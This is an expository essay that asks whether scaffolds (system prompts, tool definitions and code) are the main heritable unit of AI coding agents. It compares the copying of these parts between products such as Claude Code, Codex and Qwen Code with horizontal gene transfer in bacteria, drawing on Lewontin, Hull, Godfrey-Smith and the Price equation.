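# Copying of system prompts, tools and scaffold code between AI agent systems, and whether scaffolds are the main heritable unit

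## The parts of an agent system and how bacteria exchange genes

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by reading files, editing them and running commands. The model is the trained neural network that produces the text. The scaffold is everything else in the agent, from the written instructions to the code that performs each action. Together, a model and a scaffold form an agent system, which companies usually sell or publish as a product. Examples include Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

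Rival agent systems often behave alike. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) recorded the text that five coding agents send to their models. The earliest Claude Code release in their collection could already hand part of a task to a second model session, and the other four agents gained the same ability between June 2025 and March 2026.

Two agents may behave alike in this way because they run on the same model, or on models with similar training. Part of one scaffold may also have been copied into the other, since prompts, tool definitions and code travel between competitors through leaks, open-source releases and imitation. Or two teams may have independently solved the same problem the same way. Biologists face a similar puzzle with bacteria, which inherit most of their genes from a parent cell but also take in genes from outside their lineage.

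### From the user to the model and back

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents. They describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", meaning everything except the model. They treat "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms, but where they distinguish the two, "scaffold" means the bare structural code inside the finished product. The wider sense is more useful for questions of inheritance, because prompts and permission rules can move between products just as code can.

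Suppose a user types "fix the failing test". The scaffold wraps that sentence in a much longer request and sends it to the company that runs the model. The request includes the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. These describe the product, how to write to the user and which habits to follow when changing code. The request also includes the conversation so far, as a list of messages, each labeled with the party it is attributed to. Finally, it contains tool definitions, which tell the model what actions it can call. Each definition gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its arguments. For example, the definition of a command-line tool specifies that the command must be a string of text.

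The model answers with text for the user or with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The model cannot run anything itself, so scaffold code reads the call and permission code checks it. The permission code allows some calls, holds others until the user consents, and blocks a few. If a call is permitted, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the model a new request. Each round is a turn, and the code that repeats the rounds is the control loop. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call, or when it reaches a limit on cost or on the number of steps. None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

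Scaffolds vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent, does all of the above in about 100 lines of Python, with a single tool for running commands and two limits in place of a permission system. Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and operating-system isolation on three platforms. Barbaste and colleagues note that Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on a standard set of programming problems are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is loose because developers reported the scores themselves, using different models on different dates. Still, it suggests that most of a large scaffold serves purposes other than finishing the task, such as safety, cost control and recovery from errors.

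### What a recorded request contains

Users rarely see the requests their agents send. To capture these requests, Paixão and colleagues ran 1,911 releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode. Each release ran in a fresh container with an empty working directory and the same one-line prompt, while a local server took the place of the model provider and stored the first request to the main model. The method captured a request from 1,886 releases. They use "instruction stack" to mean all the instruction text and tool definitions that an agent sends, except the user's prompt.

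Most of an agent's instructions can be outside its system prompt. The request from Claude Code 2.1.243 is 74,078 characters long, and its 20 tool definitions take up 57,346 characters (77%). The system prompt takes up 9,517 (13%). Most of the rest is instruction text in messages, and the user's sentence makes up 0.03%.

The tool definitions also contain a good deal of behavioural instruction. One Claude Code tool, Workflow, coordinates several agents at once. Its description has 19,290 characters, more than all the instruction text in the request, and limits the tool to cases where the user has explicitly asked for such coordination. The command-line tool's description requires the model to add a line crediting Claude as co-author whenever it saves a set of changes to a project's history. That rule appears in 492 of the 493 Claude Code requests in the collection. A rival who obtained only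 the system prompt would miss both rules.

Other agents divide the material differently. Tool definitions make up 72% of the latest Qwen Code request, 63% of OpenCode's, 41% of Codex's and 19% of Gemini CLI's. The proportions can also change between releases. Claude Code 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with one tool for looking up the others, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380, and the next release restored the definitions a day later. The labels on messages don't reliably show who wrote them. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code sometimes insert a line labeled as the model's that thanks the user for the context, although no model produced it.

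These are character counts, and a long passage may matter less than a short one. The recordings cover only the first request, under fixed conditions, with no project files or user customisation. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in their copy of Claude Code's source, while the recorded request contained 20 tool definitions. The versions differ, and Claude Code can hold back some definitions until a task needs them. Paixão and colleagues state that they did not measure how any of this text affects an agent's performance.

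Permission code does not appear in the request. The instruction text includes directives about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations, which typically make up 2% to 6% of it. The check that stops a command runs outside the model, so someone who copies an agent's text gets the directives without the check.

### Vertical and horizontal inheritance

Bacteria reproduce by dividing. A cell copies its chromosome, the large DNA molecule that holds the genes it needs under ordinary conditions, and each daughter cell receives one copy. This passing of genes from parent to offspring, with occasional copying errors, is called vertical inheritance. If bacteria acquired genes only in this way, family trees drawn from different genes would all match.

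*A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life* recounts how sequencing more genomes revealed that strains of a single species carry different sets of genes. Even the evolutionary trees built from the genes that all strains share disagreed with one another. Some genes had evidently moved from one species to another. Biologists call this horizontal transfer, the movement of genetic material between organisms by any route other than descent. Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer*, cite estimates that it supplied 10% to 20% of the protein-coding genes in most bacterial genomes.

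Bacteria exchange genes by three classic routes. In conjugation, two cells come into direct contact, often through a thin appendage called a pilus, and DNA passes from the donor to the recipient. In transformation, a cell takes up loose DNA from its surroundings, such as DNA that dead cells have released. The cell has to be in a receptive state, which starvation or crowding can bring on. In transduction, a virus that infects bacteria picks up DNA in one host and injects it into the next.

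Much of the gene exchange between bacteria involves plasmids, which are small, usually circular DNA molecules that are separate from the chromosome and replicate independently. Plasmids tend to carry genes that help in special circumstances, such as genes for breaking down an unusual chemical, while the chromosome holds the genes a bacterium needs under normal conditions.

Antibiotic resistance is the standard example of horizontal gene transfer. A bacterium that receives a plasmid with a resistance gene can survive a drug that kills its neighbours. When it divides, its daughters get the plasmid too, so a gene that arrived horizontally then spreads vertically. Horizontal transfer is the main way resistance spreads among bacteria, and it can carry resistance from one genus to another. Many plasmids carry resistance to several drugs.

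A plasmid can persist for reasons other than its usefulness to the host. Many plasmids carry genes for a toxin and its antidote. A daughter cell that fails to inherit the plasmid still contains some of the toxin, soon runs out of antidote and dies. The plasmid therefore stays common whether or not its other genes help the bacteria. In software as in biology, the fact that a part is widespread doesn't show that it is beneficial, and a claim about selection requires more evidence than abundance.

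### Why some genes move more easily than others

Biologists divide the genes of a species into a core genome, which every strain has, and accessory genes, which only some strains have. Strains gain and lose accessory genes but mostly keep their core genes, although horizontal transfer can also replace a core gene with a foreign version of it.

Jain, Rivera and Lake (1999), in *Horizontal gene transfer among genomes*, drew a related distinction by function. Horizontal transfer has been extensive among operational genes, which do the cell's housekeeping, but rare among informational genes, which serve transcription and translation, the steps by which a cell reads its DNA and builds proteins from it. The paper's explanation, known as the complexity hypothesis, is that the product of an informational gene usually works as one piece of a large assembly. The ribosome, which builds proteins, contains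 dozens of different proteins that have to fit together, and one from a distant species may not fit. An enzyme that works more or less alone has fewer partners to match, so it is more likely to function in a new host.

Jones, Susko and Bielawski (2022), in *Evolution of the connectivity and indispensability of a transferable gene*, define a gene's connectivity as the number of interactions that it or its product has with the host's genes or gene products. They give the general form of the hypothesis, which is that the lower a gene's connectivity, the more likely it is to transfer successfully and be kept by the new lineage.

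Later work supports the general form of the complexity hypothesis better than its original division by function. Wellner, Lurie and Gophna (2007), in *Complexity, connectivity, and duplicability as barriers to lateral gene transfer*, found that genes for members of protein complexes had moved less often into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* only when the cell could not live without the complex, though they had expected this of complexes in general. When they counted interactions of every kind, transferred genes had fewer. Cohen, Gophna and Pupko (2011), in *The complexity hypothesis revisited*, compared proteins with similar functions and found that connectivity still made a significant difference to transfer, which is hard to explain if function is the barrier.

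Kinship between donor and recipient also matters, because a part from a close relative still fits the recipient's machinery. *Horizontal Gene Transfers in prokaryotes show differential preferences* (2009) reports that genes for translation had moved between bacteria more often than metabolic genes had, the reverse of what the simple rule predicts. Translation genes had rarely moved between bacteria and archaea, a separate and only distantly related group of single-celled organisms.

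Burch and colleagues tested connectivity and kinship together, using by-products of early bacterial genome sequencing. Researchers had cut the DNA into random fragments, inserted the fragments into plasmids and grown the plasmids in *E. coli*. Genes that harmed *E. coli* tended to drop out. The number of intact copies of a gene in the resulting collection of fragments is therefore a rough measure of how well that gene transfers, after correcting for its length and its position on the chromosome. The team had collections from 74 species and could analyse 1,295 genes.

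The design could distinguish between two explanations. Under the balance hypothesis, an extra copy of a well-connected gene does harm by upsetting the proportions in which the cell makes its proteins, so the harm should be the same however foreign the copy is. Under the complexity hypothesis, the harm comes from misfit, so it should grow as the foreign gene diverges from the native one, and grow fastest for genes with many partners. The data fit the complexity hypothesis's prediction, for both translation genes and other genes. They also showed the decline with connectivity that both hypotheses predict.

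The effect is modest. Connectivity explained 16% of the variation in average transferability across all genes, but only 2% after the team controlled for each gene's function and normal level of activity. It explained 31% in the most favourable analysis, which covered only translation genes. Smaller studies have missed the effect. An earlier experiment with 44 genes from one donor found none, which Burch and colleagues attributed to the small sample. The 2022 study *Gene transferability and sociality do not correlate with gene connectivity* reports no relationship in its title, although it also measured connectivity by counting protein interactions. The evidence fits a real but weak tendency with many exceptions.

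Burch and colleagues could test only genes that already had a counterpart in *E. coli*, so their results don't cover accessory genes such as those for antibiotic resistance. This gap matters because those genes travel on plasmids, which people have in mind when they extend the comparison to software.

### Tool definitions as plasmids

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, makes that comparison explicitly. In his scheme the model's weights correspond to the genome, and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, corresponds to vertical inheritance. Tool definitions correspond to plasmids. An agent may meet a problem that its trained abilities do not cover. It then fetches the definition of a suitable tool, say a calculator or a database interface, from a registry and adds it to the text that the model receives. The agent gains a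 new kind of action at once, with no retraining. Banu writes this as

Agent_new = Agent_old ◁ ToolSchema

where ◁ means that the tool's inputs and outputs plug into those of the agent, as opposed to running alongside without contact. His software adds a safety condition. Each tool lists the capabilities it requires, C_p, each agent can have a set of allowed capabilities, C_a, and the agent may take on the tool only if C_p ⊆ C_a, that is, if everything the tool requires is on the allowed list. An agent with read-only access to files therefore cannot acquire a tool that needs the network. Removing a tool restores the earlier agent, and Banu calls this "curing", the biologists' term for ridding a cell of a plasmid.

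Behind the vocabulary stands a formal result, and it is narrower than the vocabulary suggests. Banu describes both a gene and a single agent capability by the expression

P(y) = Σ_{o ∈ O} y^{I_o}

Here O is the set of outputs that a gene or agent capability can produce, and I_o is the set of inputs it can accept once it has produced output o. For a gene, the outputs are proteins and the inputs are regulatory signals. For an agent capability, the outputs are messages or actions and the inputs are observations. Banu proves that the two have the same form. He describes this as a shared description of interfaces, not an equivalence between the two domains, and he doesn't claim that they match in mechanism, speed or how they fail. He presents his remarks on the evolution of agents as an untested conceptual lens. He also reports that when he and others used evolutionary search to configure agents,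 it did no better than a simple random procedure.

The shared form is a weak basis for conclusions about inheritance, because a vending machine fits it too. The machine displays something and then waits for one of a fixed set of inputs. The paper also compares plasmids to tool definitions, but it does so in the discussion section, outside the proof, so the comparison has to be judged as an analogy.

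The analogy between plasmids and tool definitions has some merit, since both are small, separable from the rest of the system and able to add an ability in one step. But Banu is describing a running agent that loads a tool for the task at hand. This differs from a developer copying a competitor's tool definition into the next release of a product, where a person chooses what to take and the copy persists from release to release. A tool that an agent loads for one session is not passed on to later versions unless somebody writes it into the scaffold.

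A tool definition is also less complete than a plasmid gene. A recipient cell already has the machinery to turn almost any gene into a protein. A tool definition in a request is only a description, and the model's call will fail unless the recipient's scaffold contains code for that particular action. A tool that runs a shell command needs very little code, whereas Claude Code's Workflow tool needs code for starting and supervising other agents. If the complexity hypothesis has a counterpart in software, the shell tool should spread more easily and still work more often after being copied. The biology is a reason to test this prediction but isn't evidence that it holds for agents.

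The system prompt fits the scheme least well. One of Banu's tables lists it as the agent's interface and pairs it with the interface of a gene. Another places it, along with retrieved documents, in the "epigenome", the chemical marks that change how a cell uses its genes without changing the genes themselves. Under this second classification, a system prompt only adjusts what the model already contains. This follows from calling the weights the genome, which makes the model what agents inherit and the scaffold secondary. The formal result does not support that choice, because it concerns single capabilities and does not address where an agent's behaviour comes from or what its successors receive.

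## What it takes to be the main heritable unit

Banu chose to treat the weights as the genome, and another author could choose the scaffold. A test that does not mention DNA would help. Evolutionary theorists have several, because they have disagreed since the 1960s about whether selection works on genes, organisms or groups, and needed terms that apply to all three.

### Lewontin's conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). The population evolves while all three conditions hold. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps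 the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection.

Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance. He wrote that a population would still evolve if the correlation between parents and offspring came from culture, and that the conditions apply equally to molecules, populations and species. They don't exclude prompts or programs, and they don't require scarcity. Two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use still undergo selection as long as one divides faster. Similarly, a system prompt can become more common without pushing any other prompt out of use.

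Selection requires variation. Almost every recorded Claude Code release contains the rule about crediting Claude as co-author, so there is almost no variation for selection to act on within that product, however useful the rule is. The variation would have to come from differences between products.

Selection can also work in opposite directions at two levels. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle outside the nucleus suppresses the normal one and so becomes more common inside the cell. A fungus left with only the abnormal particle dies. An instruction in a prompt could in principle spread similarly, because developers find it easy to copy, even though it makes each product that has it slightly worse.

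### Replicators and interactors

In 1976 Richard Dawkins argued that the gene must be the unit of selection, because sexual reproduction breaks up an organism's combination of genes in every generation and only the genes persist. Stephen Jay Gould replied that selection cannot act directly on single genes, since whole organisms live or die. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, suggests that the two sides were emphasizing different parts of an account of selection they largely agreed on.

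Dawkins's general word for what persists is "replicator". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and lists three properties he attributed to replicators. They are longevity (the type lasts through its copies), fecundity (it leaves many copies) and copy-fidelity (the copies are accurate).

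The philosopher David Hull then separated two roles that the phrase "unit of selection" had been used for. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through repeated copying. An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. When soot darkened tree trunks and dark moths outlived pale ones, the genes for colour were the replicators and the moths were the interactors. In an AI agent, the replicator could be a sentence in a prompt, and the interactor could be the finished product, which customers buy or abandon.

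How large a piece counts as a replicator depends on how often reproduction breaks it up. Dawkins accepted that the entire genome of an asexual organism could count as one replicator, because it is passed on whole. Sex and gene transfer between lineages make the lasting pieces smaller. In software, a developer may copy a project's whole codebase to start a separate project, called a fork, or may copy a single tool description. If developers only forked projects, the whole scaffold would be the replicator. The more they copy individual parts instead, the smaller the replicator becomes.

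This all relies on the idea of a copy, which neither Dawkins nor Hull analysed closely. Godfrey-Smith defines Y as a replicate of X if Y resembles X in some relevant respect and X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the resemblance. X need not do the copying itself. A photocopier makes the new sheet, but the original page is the reason the sheet looks as it does. The causal requirement excludes matching instructions that two teams write without contact. It also excludes human thumbs, which recur in every generation, because a parent's thumb does not cause the child's thumb to resemble it.

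Godfrey-Smith adds that a thing can be a replicator with respect to some of its features and not others. This suggests that we can test any feature of a copied part by asking whether the copy would have been different in that feature if the original had been.

### Four borderline cases

Suppose a company copies a competitor's system prompt and changes only the product's name. If the original had contained a stricter rule about deleting files, the copy would contain it too, but a different product name in the original would not have changed the copy. The copy is therefore a replicate of the original in everything except the name, and the agent that receives it inherits all the rest.

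A paraphrase is a harder case. Suppose a developer reads the rule about deletions, closes the file and rewrites the rule in new words. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case in birds. A young bird hears an adult's song, which leaves a trace in its brain, and later sings it. The song alternates between sound and brain trace, and a change in either can pass to the next bird. The developer's rule passes through a person's understanding in much the same way, and the new version inherits the original's content but not its wording. A word-for-word comparison of two prompts can therefore miss inheritance. Whether the agent's behaviour is inherited too depends on whether the model responds to both wordings alike, which can only be determined by experiment.

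In a rewrite from a specification, one person describes what a program does and another writes new code from the description without seeing the original. Godfrey-Smith imagines a similar case, in which an organism uses its DNA to build proteins, destroys the DNA, and at the end of its life rebuilds DNA from the proteins. The rebuilt DNA is a replicate of the original, provided that an indirect causal link is enough, but the proteins are not, because they are unlike the DNA. A specification plays the role of the proteins but records much less. If it requires the agent to ask before deleting, the new code inherits that behaviour, but not the order of the checks, the function names or an unnoticed bug, because none of these was in the description. As more people and documents come between the original and the result, it becomes harder to name one source for the resemblance, and the concept of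 a replicator stops being useful.

The last case is a change of model under an unchanged scaffold. The scaffold's copy-fidelity is perfect, but the agent may behave differently because a different model now processes the same text. A part can therefore be copied perfectly even when behaviour is poorly inherited.

### Six candidates

Unlike replication, which concerns a structure, reproduction makes new individuals and so raises a separate problem of what to count. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, sorts reproducers into three kinds. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains its own machinery for reproducing. A collective reproducer, such as a human body or a honey bee colony, consists of simple reproducers or smaller collectives. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, depends on machinery outside itself, in these cases the cell that copies it.

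"Scaffolded" in this sense describes how something multiplies, not which part of an agent it belongs to, so the term is unrelated to an AI agent's scaffold. A model's weights are a scaffolded reproducer too, since a file of numbers cannot copy itself, and so is a prompt.

Godfrey-Smith applies the same test for units of selection to genes, groups, artifacts and ideas. They must vary, pass on traits when they reproduce and differ in reproductive success. This test is close to Lewontin's. The table shows whether six parts or combinations of parts of an agent system meet it, and whether they fit Hull's two roles. A product line is the succession of releases under one name.

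| Candidate | Lewontin's conditions | Replicator | Interactor | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sentence | Can meet all three | Yes, when people copy it closely | Rarely | Scaffolded: people and computers copy it |
| Tool definition | Can meet all three | Yes, though it also needs working code | Rarely, except where users choose single tools | Scaffolded |
| Whole scaffold | Meets them if people fork some scaffolds more than others | In forks | Sometimes, when developers compare scaffolds on one model | Scaffolded |
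| Model | Can meet them where people copy and retrain published weights | The weights are; a successor trained from scratch is doubtful | Often | Scaffolded |
| Model-scaffold pair | Meets them only if both parts pass on together | Only while the pair stays together | Yes | Scaffolded, if at all |
| Product line | Fails the test of reproduction unless it splits | No | Yes | Mostly persists without multiplying |

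*Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto's review of the main concepts in the field, argues that an entity need not be an individual to be a unit of selection. A sentence in a prompt does nothing alone and has no clear boundary, but on this view the unclear boundary does not rule it out as a unit of selection.

The whole scaffold resembles a collective reproducer in having many parts that work together, but its parts are not simple reproducers. It also lacks a bottleneck, another feature Godfrey-Smith looks for in collectives. An animal begins as one cell, so a small change at that stage can alter everything that grows from it, whereas a fork starts with all its files in place.

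It is unclear whether models reproduce at all, as a heritable unit must. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, an article on whether humans and AI could together form new evolutionary individuals, Rainey (2026) places today's language models among systems that show "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update these systems and keep the improvements, but the systems do not reproduce independently. This description fits a hosted service better than a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, because such a model can have many descendants.

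If ten products send their requests to the same model on its maker's servers, they will resemble one another in ways that come from that model, even though nobody copied the weights for each product. This could be called inheritance, since each new product obtains behaviour that older products already had, or a shared environment, like the soil two plants grow in. The choice affects how much behaviour models appear to transmit.

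To count as the main heritable unit together, a model and its scaffold must meet the conditions as a pair. Rainey likewise argues that selection could act on a combination of humans and AI systems only if some stable rule of transmission gave offspring both components. A company that ships its own model and scaffold together in every release follows such a rule within its product line. A competitor that copies the prompt and runs it on another model separates the pair.

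Product lines are the most visible of the six but do worst on reproduction, because each release normally replaces the one before. Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about metamorphosis, in which a caterpillar has exactly one butterfly as its successor. If releases only replace each other and lines never multiply, some lines can be fitter than others only if some die out, so the population keeps shrinking. Forks are the exception because they turn one line into two.

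In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) requires of reproduction that a new individual appear, mainly through the causal role of particular earlier ones of the same kind. The parent can supply form without matter, as when a retrovirus causes a cell to build new virus particles from the cell's own materials. He is much more doubtful about prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold, because a prion seems to reshape something that was already there. A product that takes over a competitor's tool description is like the protein that a prion reshapes. It already existed and has changed in one respect, so it is not the competitor's offspring, but the description inside it is a new copy with a definite parent.

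### Counting copies with the Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes during copying. Let zᵢ be the value of some trait in individual i, wᵢ the number of copies that i leaves, and Δzᵢ the difference between the average trait value of those copies and zᵢ itself. A bar marks an average over the population. Then

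Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

E is the average over all parents. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when parents with high trait values leave more copies than others, so the first term measures selection. The second term measures any difference between the copies and their parents.

Take four products, A, B, C and D. The trait is an instruction to ask before deleting files, with value 1 if the product has it and 0 if it does not. A and B have it, C and D don't, and the average is 0.5. Suppose that A leaves three copies, B leaves one, and C and D leave none. The average number of copies is w̄ = 1. The covariance is the average of the products wᵢzᵢ minus the product of the two averages:

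Cov(w, z) = (3×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 + 0×0)/4 − 1×0.5 = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

If copying is perfect, every Δzᵢ is zero, so the second term is also zero. The average rises by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and all four copies have the instruction.

Now let one of A's three copies lose the instruction. A's copies average 2/3, so Δz for A is −1/3. The second term becomes

E(w Δz) = (3 × (−1/3) + 1×0 + 0 + 0)/4 = −0.25

Selection is as strong as before, but faulty copying cancels half of its effect, so the average rises by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and ends at 0.75. This matches a direct count, since three of the four copies have the instruction.

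The result also depends on what one counts. Suppose all four companies stay in business. A and B keep their passages of instructions in the next release, while C and D replace theirs with copies of A's. If we count passages of text, the numbers are the same as before. A's passage has three successors, one each in A, C and D, B's has one, and the old passages in C and D have none. The selection term is 0.5 and the copying term is zero.

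If we count products, each of the four has exactly one successor, so every wᵢ is 1, the covariance is zero, and selection appears to have had no effect. C and D have each changed from 0 to 1, so the second term is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and accounts for the whole rise. The events are the same in both calculations, but horizontal transfer counts as change during transmission if the unit is the product line and can count as selection if the unit is the passage.

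A positive covariance does not show that the trait caused the copying. A and B both have the instruction, yet A leaves three times as many copies, so something else about A must matter. Perhaps its company is better known, or its source code is public. The covariance would still be 0.5 if such factors explained the whole pattern and the instruction had no effect on copying.

### Three meanings of "main"

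Whether scaffolds are the "main" heritable unit depends on what the word measures, and people could mean at least three things by it.

The claim that scaffolds are the main heritable unit could mean that they explain most of the differences in behaviour between agents. The share they explain depends on which agents are compared. If ten agents run on one model with the same settings, scaffolds account for all the systematic differences between them, but if the ten share a scaffold and run on ten different models, the models account for those differences. In a realistic collection, both scaffolds and models vary, and some differences arise only from particular pairings of the two.

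People who call scaffolds the main heritable unit could mean that scaffold parts are copied from one product line to another with the fewest errors. But trivial text can easily meet this standard. A licence notice may be copied unchanged through hundreds of projects without affecting how the agents behave. Godfrey-Smith has a similar worry about culture in general. He thinks genuine replicators might be rare, or confined to unimportant phenomena involving photocopiers. Exact copying also doesn't clearly favour scaffolds over model weights, because a downloaded weights file is identical to its source.

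Or they could mean that selection acts on scaffolds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes Hull's interactor as an entity on which selection acts directly. Customers mostly choose among finished products, so the best candidate for the interactor is usually the model and scaffold together. A scaffold qualifies by itself when developers compare several scaffolds on the same model.

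As with the moths, the main heritable unit can be different things depending on what the term means. Asking which part "ultimately benefits" from the process adds nothing. Godfrey-Smith regards most such talk as metaphor, because once we know what was copied and what affected the copying, there is no further fact about which part benefits.

A heritable unit is something that, when copied, makes later systems behave like earlier ones. This excludes a licence notice, which has no effect on behaviour, and a brilliant prompt that nobody copies or keeps. Calling scaffolds the main heritable unit therefore means that most of the behavioural differences passed from earlier agents to later ones are passed through scaffolds.

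A scaffold does nothing without a model, but that doesn't make the model the main heritable unit. Godfrey-Smith separates the question of how an organism is rebuilt in each generation from the question of how differences between parents reach their offspring. Rebuilding an organism takes the whole life cycle with all its machinery, while the concept of a replicator helps to answer the second question. Even if every agent needs a model, the differences between agents could be inherited through something else, and whether they are is an empirical question.

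### The argument in six premises

The case for scaffolds can now be set out as follows.

1. Developers copy parts of scaffolds from one product to another.
2. Many of the likenesses between scaffolds come from this copying, and the copies last.
3. Scaffolds account for much of the difference in behaviour between agent systems.
4. Copied parts keep their effects in the systems that receive them.
5. Models transmit behaviour less than scaffolds do.
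6. Parts of scaffolds spread because of the effects they have.

Premises 1 to 5 concern inheritance. If they all hold strongly enough, scaffolds are the main heritable unit, whatever caused their parts to spread. The further claim that selection acts on scaffolds requires premise 6.

Documented cases of copying would establish premise 1 but leave premise 2 open, because two products may share a hundred features even if their developers copied only three of them. Copies must also last. A borrowed part that lasted only a day, as Claude Code's switch to a single lookup tool did, would have little chance to make later systems resemble earlier ones.

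Even if scaffolds have large effects on behaviour (premise 3), those effects might not carry over to other systems (premise 4). An instruction to plan before editing might help one model and slow another down. Genes raise a related problem, because their effects depend on the other genes around them, and Godfrey-Smith reports that biologists disagree over whether the average of those effects can be treated as a real causal power of the gene. If it can, nearly all of evolution can in principle be described gene by gene, but the description fails if averaging distorts the causes. If a prompt improves results by ten points in one product and lowers them by ten in another, its average effect is zero, which is wrong for both products.

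Premise 5 is a comparison, so evidence about scaffolds alone cannot support it. Rainey's view that language models persist without reproducing doesn't support it either, because he accepts that retraining keeps improvements and that they accumulate from version to version. This transmits behaviour even if no population of models evolves by natural selection. If adopting a competitor's hosted model also counts as transmission, models transmit a good deal of behaviour.

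Premise 6 can fail while the other five hold. Godfrey-Smith notes that a replicator can remain neutral forever, becoming rarer or more common only by chance. Developers might copy a whole file to get one useful tool, and also copy twenty instructions that do nothing. Those instructions would be copies and might last for years. In the Price equation, they would share the useful tool's positive covariance. To show that selection favours a part, one must therefore show that it would have spread less if its effects had been different.

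### Why bacteria cannot settle the matter

An argument by analogy with bacteria skips these premises. Its conclusion is that scaffold parts must matter most in the heredity of agents, because agents exchange them as bacteria exchange genes across species, and the exchanged genes can decide whether a cell survives.

Bacterial genomes accumulated transferred genes over a long history, but at any one division a daughter cell receives practically its whole genome from its parent, including genes that an ancestor acquired by transfer. If agents resemble bacteria in this respect, each release will get most of its content from the previous release and only a little from competitors.

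A small share of the genes can still account for a large share of the differences. When bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic, one resistance gene on a plasmid may determine which of them survive, while the thousands of genes they share explain none of the difference. Without the drug, the same gene may have no effect. Biologists learned when the gene mattered by testing bacteria with and without the drug, which they could not have learned from knowing that the gene had arrived by transfer. Similarly, knowing that a prompt was copied does not establish its effect, which has to be tested under different conditions.

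The comparison also leaves open what corresponds to the cell. In Banu's scheme, the cell is the model, and tools arrive from outside. But the cell could equally be the codebase, which a company keeps and edits from release to release, with a new model arriving from outside when the company switches suppliers.

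## How prompts, tools and code pass from one product to another

The first premise is that developers copy parts of scaffolds from one product to another. This includes forks, which start a new product, and transfers of single parts, such as a paragraph of instructions or a file format, into an existing product. The important forks are public and undisputed. The evidence for transfers ranges from credits in source code to a lawsuit that ended without a ruling.

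GitHub, where most of these projects publish their code, also uses "fork" for the personal copy of a repository that any user can make with one click. Such a copy may never be changed or used, so GitHub's fork counts are a poor guide to how many new product lines exist.

### Forks

Roo Code is a fork of Cline, an open-source coding agent that runs inside a code editor. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) used this known relationship to check their method for finding similar prompts, and the two products were the closest match between different vendors.

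Alibaba based Qwen Code on Gemini CLI, adapting it to run its own Qwen models. Google publishes Gemini CLI under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows such reuse. Qwen Code's first stable release came in July 2025, a month after Gemini CLI's, according to the release histories that Paixão and colleagues collected.

Because a fork takes the whole scaffold at once, each tool definition arrives together with the code that performs the action.

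Qwen Code's developers later added guidance on memory and on keeping a to-do list, which Paixão and colleagues traced to Claude Code by its wording. By April 2026, Qwen Code was therefore sending an Alibaba model instructions that came partly from Google by descent and partly from Anthropic by transfer. A family tree of the product would show only the descent from Google.

Forks can also keep a scaffold in development when the original project stalls. Aider, one of the first coding agents, has had no stable release since February 2026, and volunteers continue to develop its architecture in a fork named aider-ce.

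### Parts copied into existing products

The best documentation of these transfers comes from Barbaste and colleagues, who compared the source code of eight agents in April and July 2026 and added three more in July. One transfer involves hooks, which are fixed points in the control loop where users can attach their own commands. In Claude Code, for example, a command attached to the event PreToolUse runs before a tool call and can block it. In April, hooks of this kind set Claude Code apart from the other agents. By July, nine of the eleven agents had them, and Codex used Claude Code's event names word for word.

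Two teams could easily decide independently to let users intervene before a tool call, but they are unlikely to invent the same list of names. If Anthropic had chosen different names, Codex would almost certainly use those instead, so the names meet the test for a copy. The evidence is less clear for other agents. The open-source agent OpenHands uses pre_tool_use and post_tool_use, which are the same words in Python's usual naming style. Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's coding agent, uses before_tool and after_tool, which could be a paraphrase or an independent choice.

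OpenAI copied only the names. Codex is written in Rust and Claude Code in TypeScript, so OpenAI's programmers had to write the code behind the names. A hook also does nothing until a user attaches a command to it. The shared names make it easier for users to move their commands from one agent to the other, but they don't make the two agents behave alike.

Codex also has an importer for Claude Code users. It finds the session records that Claude Code stores on the user's disk, converts them to Codex's format and offers to translate the settings file. To write the importer, OpenAI's developers had to study their competitor's file formats. But the importer moves one user's conversations and preferences into that user's installation of Codex, not into the next release, so it is weaker evidence for the premise than the hook names are.

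Barbaste and colleagues found several other borrowings. The recipients include Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, and Pi, which has a deliberately small core. The sources include OpenClaw, an assistant that users reach through messaging apps, and Goose, which the company Block created.

| Recipient | Source | What the recipient's developers took | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
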